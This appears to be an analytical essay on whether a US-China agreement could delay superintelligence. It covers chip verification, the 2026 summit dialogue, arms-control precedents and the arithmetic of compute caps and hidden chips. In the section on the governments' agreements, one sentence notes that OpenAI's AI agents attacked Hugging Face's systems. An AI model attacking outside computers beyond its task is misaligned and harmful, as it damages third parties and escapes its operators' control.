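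Companies would also worry about inspectors stealing their methods. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that could be added to existing hardware and would release only information both sides had agreed on in advance, so confidential data would never leave the building. The equipment is still only a design, and its author has asked readers to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten expects suitable equipment to take one or two years to prepare.

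Research on algorithms leaves much less evidence. A researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips, which satellites cannot detect. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But this assumes that people do the research. If AI agents take over the work, inspectors will have far fewer people to interview and will have to look for evidence in the data centres, where companies most want secrecy.

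### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

Nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced limits AI development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in a fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's one-page statement covered the same two arrangements in little detail, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

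The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to a headline in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). Even if the two countries only warn each other about accidents and share how they test their models, the dialogue could help with a later agreement. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions later. A channel would also be useful if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the victim mistook the attack for a deliberate one.

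On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and talked about military uses of AI. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The difference could matter a lot for small drone strikes. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so outsiders cannot check which version the leaders meant.

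Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower but better documented understanding in November 2024. They agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. Neither this understanding nor the later one would stop a country from building a superintelligence as fast as possible.

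The American government has rejected slowing down. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that, after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

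Kratsios' objection applies most clearly to MIRI's draft, which would create an international body with power over every member. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would only check that it did. But Plan A would also have American companies publish their research, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States was leading.

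China has been friendlier to cooperation but has not publicly offered to slow down. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China is also trying to establish a global organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Semafor's *View*. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept Plan A, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, saying that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading". To agree to a slowdown, an American president would probably have to fear losing control of AI more than losing the lead.

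### The main objections

A government that believed superintelligence would decide who ruled the world would have a strong incentive to cheat on an agreement to delay it. The incentive would be much stronger than under earlier treaties, when a country that hid a few missiles gained little because its rival still had thousands. Scher and colleagues accept that a single violation could be fatal. They note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea joined the treaty, left and acquired them too.

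Supporters of an agreement reply that a secret project would have only the few chips it managed to hide and would fall behind. *Additional research for Plan A* says this is still very uncertain. A government, like a company, has little reason to keep racing in secret if it expects to lose control of its AI, but it also has to trust that its rival expects to lose control too.

Joint secrecy would not solve the problem. In the discussion of Plan A, another commenter asked what would happen if the two governments supervised research together, kept it from the public and discovered an extremely efficient algorithm. Each could then run superintelligences on a few chips hidden from the other.

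The lost benefits would also be large. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, each year of delay would mean millions of deaths that it could have prevented. MIRI admits that its draft agreement gives up valuable AI and says that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify this. The AI Futures Project says its own Plan A would not give up much. It expects output to roughly double each year in the 2030s under the plan, with AI at the level of top experts doing most jobs, and says that even today's AI could transform the economy over 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt the forecast for the 2030s, since they expect adoption to be slow at any level of capability. By their reasoning, a delay would sacrifice fewer benefits and prevent less harm.

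An agreement strong enough to work would give governments a register of the world's AI chips and a list of the researchers who know how to use them, both of which would be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues reply that, without an agreement, between one and ten people may end up controlling the first superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That comparison depends on how likely and how close superintelligence is. If it is decades away, a treaty would create the surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

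Two countries would also be making rules for everyone else. Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union each have something the agreement needs, and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. Canada and Mongolia might not want to host other countries' military targets. Plan A predicts that worldwide participation will be "surprisingly easy", but Friedman thinks this just assumes these conflicts won't arise.

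A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, also points out that Plan A explains in detail how the two governments would watch each other and threaten each other's data centres, but hardly explains how they would make decisions together. For example, American scientists might think AI was safe enough to raise the limit in 2036 while Chinese scientists disagreed. The plan needs a rule for such disagreements, because otherwise the frustrated side could leave. Under MIRI's draft, the council can act only if both countries agree, but this rule makes the restrictions very hard to relax.

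Friedman also doubts that making data centres easy to destroy would keep the peace. A country may be tempted to strike first when targets are vulnerable, especially if it thinks it could prevent retaliation. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when both sides had submarines that could survive an attack, but data centres cannot be hidden in the same way. Destroying a data centre is much less terrible than destroying a city, so a government might do it over a fairly small violation. This makes the threat more believable, but it also makes accidents more likely.

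### Two arms-control treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, but still limited their nuclear weapons. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each side inspected the other's bases, and both met the limits on time. The treaty ran its full term, to 2009. Its successor, New START, worked for about twelve years, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. New START expired in 2026.

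START I is good evidence that rivals can verify an agreement without trusting each other. It covered objects that are fairly easy to count, such as missile silos, and large data centres are also fairly easy to count. But negotiators worked on the treaty intermittently for nine years, and it took another three to come into force. An AI treaty that took as long would be ready in 2038. Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies were inside the American atomic bomb project. Governments can move faster when they share an urgent danger, though the Americans and Soviets had already been attacked by the same enemy alliance.

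The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons completely when it came into force in 1975, but then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people to turn diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Many of them worked in institutes that seemed to be doing civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

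The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to the problem of secret research on algorithms, because work on weapons and work on vaccines used much of the same equipment and the convention had no inspectors. The Soviet case also weakens MIRI's argument that AI research is easy to watch because so few people can do it. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet it stayed largely hidden for fourteen years, longer than the whole delay in Plan A. A whistleblower eventually exposed it, as MIRI hopes would happen with AI, but much too late to be useful in a race that might last a year or two.

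An AI treaty would at first be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention. A biological weapons laboratory needs little that a vaccine factory doesn't have, whereas training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips. As long as that is true, inspectors could verify an AI agreement more as they did START I, by monitoring hardware. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, because training a model of the same capability then takes fewer chips.

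### How likely an agreement is

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. This estimate might be optimistic because it comes from people who want the plan to succeed. Since they gave it in July, Washington and Beijing have started talking regularly about AI, but the American government has also repeatedly said it will not slow down. The estimate is also hard to score because people could disagree about whether a weaker deal counted as "something like" Plan A.

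The AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts leave governments less time to agree than its Plan A scenario does. In Plan A, the two governments agree in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the governments would have to agree about two years earlier than in the scenario, possibly before the monitoring equipment was ready. They could still order a simple pause and send inspectors to count chips, which would take much less preparation.

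The invented forecaster from the first section had a median of 2030 without a slowdown. If she gave a 5% chance to an agreement that delayed superintelligence by ten years, her median would be about six months later. With a 20% chance, it would be two and a half years later, in mid-2032. As in the earlier example, both shifts are somewhat too large, since an agreement could come too late to matter.

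## How much time a limit on computing power would buy

A ten-year limit on computing power might delay superintelligence by less than ten years. Researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms, so a training run of the permitted size would produce a more capable AI each year, until one produced superintelligence. How long that would take depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate differ a lot.

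### How long algorithms need to close the gap

Suppose a treaty freezes the largest training run at today's size. Let G be the gap that remains, meaning how many times more effective compute superintelligence requires than that run provides. Only better algorithms can now close it, so the formula for compute-based forecasts loses its term for growth in physical computing power. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, the wait under the cap, in years, is

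ln(G) / ln(a)

The delay is the wait with a cap minus the wait without one. The wait without a cap is ln(G) / ln(p × a), where p is the factor by which physical computing power would have grown each year.

The table uses an invented gap of 1,000 and assumes that computing power would otherwise grow fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress, per year | Wait without a cap | Wait under the cap | Delay |
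|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 6x | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 22 months |
| 60x | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |

If superintelligence was T years away without a cap, a cap delays it by T × ln(p) / ln(a) years, where p is the growth factor for computing power and a is the growth factor for efficiency over the same period. If computing power grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, the cap adds about a year and a half for every year that was left, so the delay is much longer if the cap starts early.

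T has to come from a forecast that assumes no slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is suitable because its forecasts assume AI companies are "going as fast as is technically feasible". Its median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2030 (Lifland). At the same growth rates, a cap starting in January 2027 would delay that milestone by about 15 months if Kokotajlo is right and by more than four years if Lifland is.

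A cap adds less time if computing power would have grown slowly without it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because companies now have to wait years for new data centres and chip factories. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year without a treaty, closing the 1,000-fold gap would take 4.6 years, and the cap would add 1.7 years instead of 3.7.

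A treaty can also set its limit below the size of existing runs. The limit in MIRI's draft is about a fiftieth of the largest run at the beginning of 2025, so algorithms would have to make up another factor of 50. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that would take an extra three and a half years.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The usual estimate is that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites this figure from earlier research on language models, and MIRI's draft also relies on it. The image-recognition study that misled Cotra implies only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

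Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. Across that interval, closing the 1,000-fold gap under a cap would take anywhere from just over ten years to less than two. The interval is so wide because they measured algorithmic progress indirectly. They took the growth in METR's time horizons, estimated how much of it larger training runs could explain, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimate of what larger runs contribute comes from just two families of open models, and any error in it carries over to the estimate for algorithms.

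Researchers also measure different things. Some count only pretraining, and others include the training that comes after it, which has produced many of the recent gains. Better training data can count as a better algorithm, since it lets a company reach the same score with less computing power. The results also depend on the benchmark, because companies can train small models specifically to do well on a popular test.

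The biggest source of confusion is probably the difference between catching up and going first. Once somebody has built an AI with a certain ability, other developers know that the ability is possible and roughly how large a model it took. They can train a smaller model on the larger one's answers and skip the approaches that failed. The computing power needed to match last year's best model can therefore fall very quickly, even if the best model itself is improving slowly. For example, ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies' reliance on American models keeps them about seven months closer to the frontier.

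Under a worldwide cap, nobody would have a superintelligence to copy, so the slower rate at the frontier is the right one for estimating when the first could arrive. A rate like 60-fold, if it is ever correct, would apply to how soon a small group could reproduce something a large company had already built. Treaty negotiators have to consider both rates, because others could try to reproduce a model trained just before the cap.

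### Whether a cap also slows the algorithms

The table assumes that researchers find improvements just as fast under a cap as before it. If the cap also makes chips for experiments scarce, algorithms will improve more slowly and the delay will be longer.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, looked at how much computing power past discoveries had required. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and how many operations per second its hardware could do.

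Many of the discoveries required little computation. The researchers who invented the transformer trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could confirm that the answer was unchanged without training a model.

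Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019. He concluded that a cap alone was unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's draft lets anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, which is one reason it needs a separate ban on research.

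Losing half of the innovations could still lengthen the delay from 3.7 years to ten. If each one had contributed the same percentage improvement, the logarithm of yearly progress, ln(a), would fall by half, and threefold progress would become about 1.7-fold (the square root of three). The wait under the cap would then double from 6.3 years to 12.6, while the wait without a cap would stay at 2.6 years.

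The innovations certainly did not contribute equally, though, and Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. He suggests measuring how much computing power each innovation saved, which would be much more informative. A cap would hardly slow progress if the few largest gains came from experiments that used little computing power, but it could slow progress by much more than half if those experiments mostly produced small refinements.

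The count has other weaknesses. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work that showed an idea still helped in a large model, so the research took more computing power than his figures. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner, so they might have needed less than his figures. He also had to leave out secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining, which now uses a larger share of the computing budget than it did for these two models.

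Some gains require large systems. ZeRO, a method of spreading one model's training across many chips, took almost no computation in total, but developing it required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s running at once. Some gains also grow with the size of the training run, as the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks does, so measurements made during rapid scaling probably overstate how much the same ideas would help under a strict cap. Researchers working only with small models might also reject ideas that look useless at that size but would work well in larger ones.

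The experiments behind new ideas are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the total number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. It is unclear whether researchers now need larger experiments or are just running them because they have the chips. If they do need larger experiments, a fixed cap will hinder them more every year.

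### What happens when computing power stops growing

Whitfill and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Barnett because they treat computing power for experiments as the only important input to algorithmic progress. Their projected delays for month-long tasks, four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%, assume that growth in computing power slows, not that computing power is capped.

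If a cap limited only the size of training runs, not experiments, their estimates imply that time horizons would double every 14 or 15 months, about half as fast as in METR's original trend. A cap on all research computing would slow progress much more, because improvements get harder to find and, in the model, only more experiments can compensate. With the number of experiments fixed, progress would keep slowing.

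Suppose, for example, that algorithms start out improving threefold a year, and that further improvements get harder to find in proportion to how efficient the algorithms already are. With a fixed supply of experiments, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. After ten years, algorithms would be 12 times as efficient, compared with 59,000 times if they had kept improving threefold a year. Closing the 1,000-fold gap would take about 900 years.

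The 900-year figure shows how much the result depends on whether researchers can substitute their own effort for experiments, though it is not a sound basis for planning. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, using estimates that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input at OpenAI and that its staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. If computing power did not grow at all, algorithmic progress would eventually be about 1.35-fold a year under the same estimates, and a 1,000-fold gap would take 23 years to close. By then the staff would have grown about 50,000-fold, which is possible only if nearly all of them are AI agents.

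The dispute about AI-driven research affects how much time a cap would buy. Companies could still run their existing models as researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If AI labour can replace experiments and each improvement makes the next one come sooner, algorithmic progress would speed up under the cap and the delay could be very short. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume this does not happen, and say their forecasts hold only until it does.

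Their results also depend on whether the benefits of scale hold up. When they allowed for the slight levelling off in their data, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. On the other hand, companies that couldn't buy more chips would have money left to spend on algorithms. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expected this spending to partly make up for limits on computing power, so that the limits would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat.

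The study's dates are already too late to use directly. METR's published 80% horizon had reached 3.1 hours by May 2026, nearly six doublings short of a working month (about 166 hours). At the recent pace of four months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, about when the projected slowdown in OpenAI's computing power begins. Most of the seven-year delay would then disappear, because little of the growth to that horizon would happen during the slowdown.

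### Limiting the share used for research

A government could instead limit the share of each company's computing power that goes to improving AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by roughly a year. In the paper's example, a company without the limit uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Companies would regularly publish how they divided their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures.

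A rough calculation supports their estimate. Cutting research's share of computing from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of what it had for research. But if its total supply grows fivefold a year, 15% of that supply will match the original amount of research computing after about 11 months. A limit on the share therefore causes a delay of about a year and then stops adding to it, apart from any effect of the experiments the company missed. A fixed cap on the amount of computing adds to the delay for as long as it lasts.

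Larsen and Dean do not think one year would be enough to make superintelligence safe. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. On the proposal's website, they admit that companies determined to cheat could get around a basic audit, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

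### The jump when the limit ends

Factories can keep making chips while training runs are capped. If companies keep buying those chips to serve customers, they can switch all of them to training on the day the cap ends. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes Davidson's criticism of Plan A, in which he calls such chips "dry tinder".

The effect can cancel most of the delay. With the same 1,000-fold gap and threefold annual algorithmic progress, algorithms would be 27 times as efficient by the end of a three-year cap. If the stock of chips had kept growing fivefold a year, it would be 125 times as large. Together these would give over 3,000 times the original effective compute, so the first full-sized training run would more than close the gap. Without the cap, superintelligence would have arrived after 2.6 years, so the cap would have delayed it by about five months, plus the time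 the run takes.

If the treaty had also held the growth in chips to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would have been about 16 months. A limit on the total stock of chips therefore causes a much longer delay than a limit on how companies use them, at least if the agreement might end early. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* mentions a version of Plan A that would limit computing power instead of algorithms, and notes that it would also be easier to enforce. The drawback is that people would have fewer chips for running existing AI.

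Governments that expect a cap have a reason to buy chips early. Chips stockpiled before the agreement have the same effect as chips made during it, and negotiations that take years leave plenty of time to build a stockpile.

### Hidden chips

A secret project doesn't have to wait for the cap to end. A supplement to *AI 2040* on covert projects estimates that governments could trace all but 1.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

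Past chip smuggling is a reason to be careful with that number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could find them if the Chinese government cooperated, but finding them would be much harder if the government were hiding them.

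Suppose a secret project kept a tenth of the middle estimate, or 66,000 chips. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, they would do about 8 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is roughly 800 times the largest run MIRI's draft would allow. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a project that obeyed the limit would need about six years to make up the difference.

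The secret project would have this advantage only if its algorithms were as good as everyone else's. Under Plan A they could be, because companies would publish their research. MIRI's draft would leave less published research to use, but a strict cap makes a given number of hidden chips a bigger advantage, since everyone else has so few. A looser cap reduces the reward for cheating but also shortens the delay when everyone complies.

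### How long an agreement might last

Suppose an agreement has a constant 15% chance of collapsing each year. It would last about 6.7 years on average (1/0.15). It would have a 44% chance of lasting five years but only a 20% chance of lasting ten, so a plan for a ten-year delay would probably fail.

The AI Futures Project is more hopeful than that about its own plan. *AI 2040* has a supplement on how the deal might decline, and Friedman reports that the project's analysis gives the deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would last about 16 years on average before either happened.

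Nuclear treaties offer a rough comparison. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists four between Washington and Moscow. START I and New START each lasted about 15 years, and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty lasted eight, from 2003 to 2011. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. The average is nearly ten years if START II counts as zero, which fits a yearly risk of collapse of about 10%. But four treaties are too few to establish a rate, and some ended on schedule or were replaced rather than collapsing.

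The risk would probably also change over time. As algorithms improved, a government would need fewer extra chips to reach superintelligence, so it would be more tempted to leave the agreement. A change of president or a war could raise the risk suddenly. Reliable monitoring would lower it, because each government would have less reason to suspect the other.

A deal that lasts 6.7 years on average may delay superintelligence by less than that, because any chips that pile up during the deal become available all at once when it collapses. In the example above, a deal that lasted three years delayed it by only five months.

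### Months or a decade

The delay is likely to be a matter of months if the cap starts when superintelligence is about a year away and AI is already doing much of the research. If AI raises yearly algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold (doubling its logarithm), the cap delays superintelligence by about nine months for each year that remained when it began. A large stock of idle chips or an early collapse of the cap would shorten the delay further.

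A ten-year delay would require several conditions to hold together. The cap would have to start at least two or three years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and the shortage of experiments would have to roughly halve the logarithm of yearly progress. Governments would also have to limit the stock of chips, find nearly all the hidden ones and maintain the agreement for more than a decade. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, it is already too late to start the cap in time.

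The most useful evidence would show how well researchers do with few chips. An AI company could give some of its teams, chosen at random, a tenth of their usual computing power for a year, then test every team's improvements in the same large model. If the restricted teams did nearly as well as the others, Barnett would be right that a cap does little to slow algorithmic progress. A second group of restricted teams, with more AI agents but no extra chips, would show whether AI labour can make up for running fewer experiments.

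China is already a rough natural experiment, since export controls have limited its companies' access to chips. Barnett thinks the hardware in countries subject to the controls is probably enough for current algorithmic innovation. He traced 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. A better test would compare how much computing power Chinese and American companies save each year through their own discoveries rather than each other's.

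Governments would not need a treaty to test the estimates of how many chips are hidden. They could choose a batch of chips sold two or three years ago, try to find every one using sales records and inspections, and publish the share they could not find.
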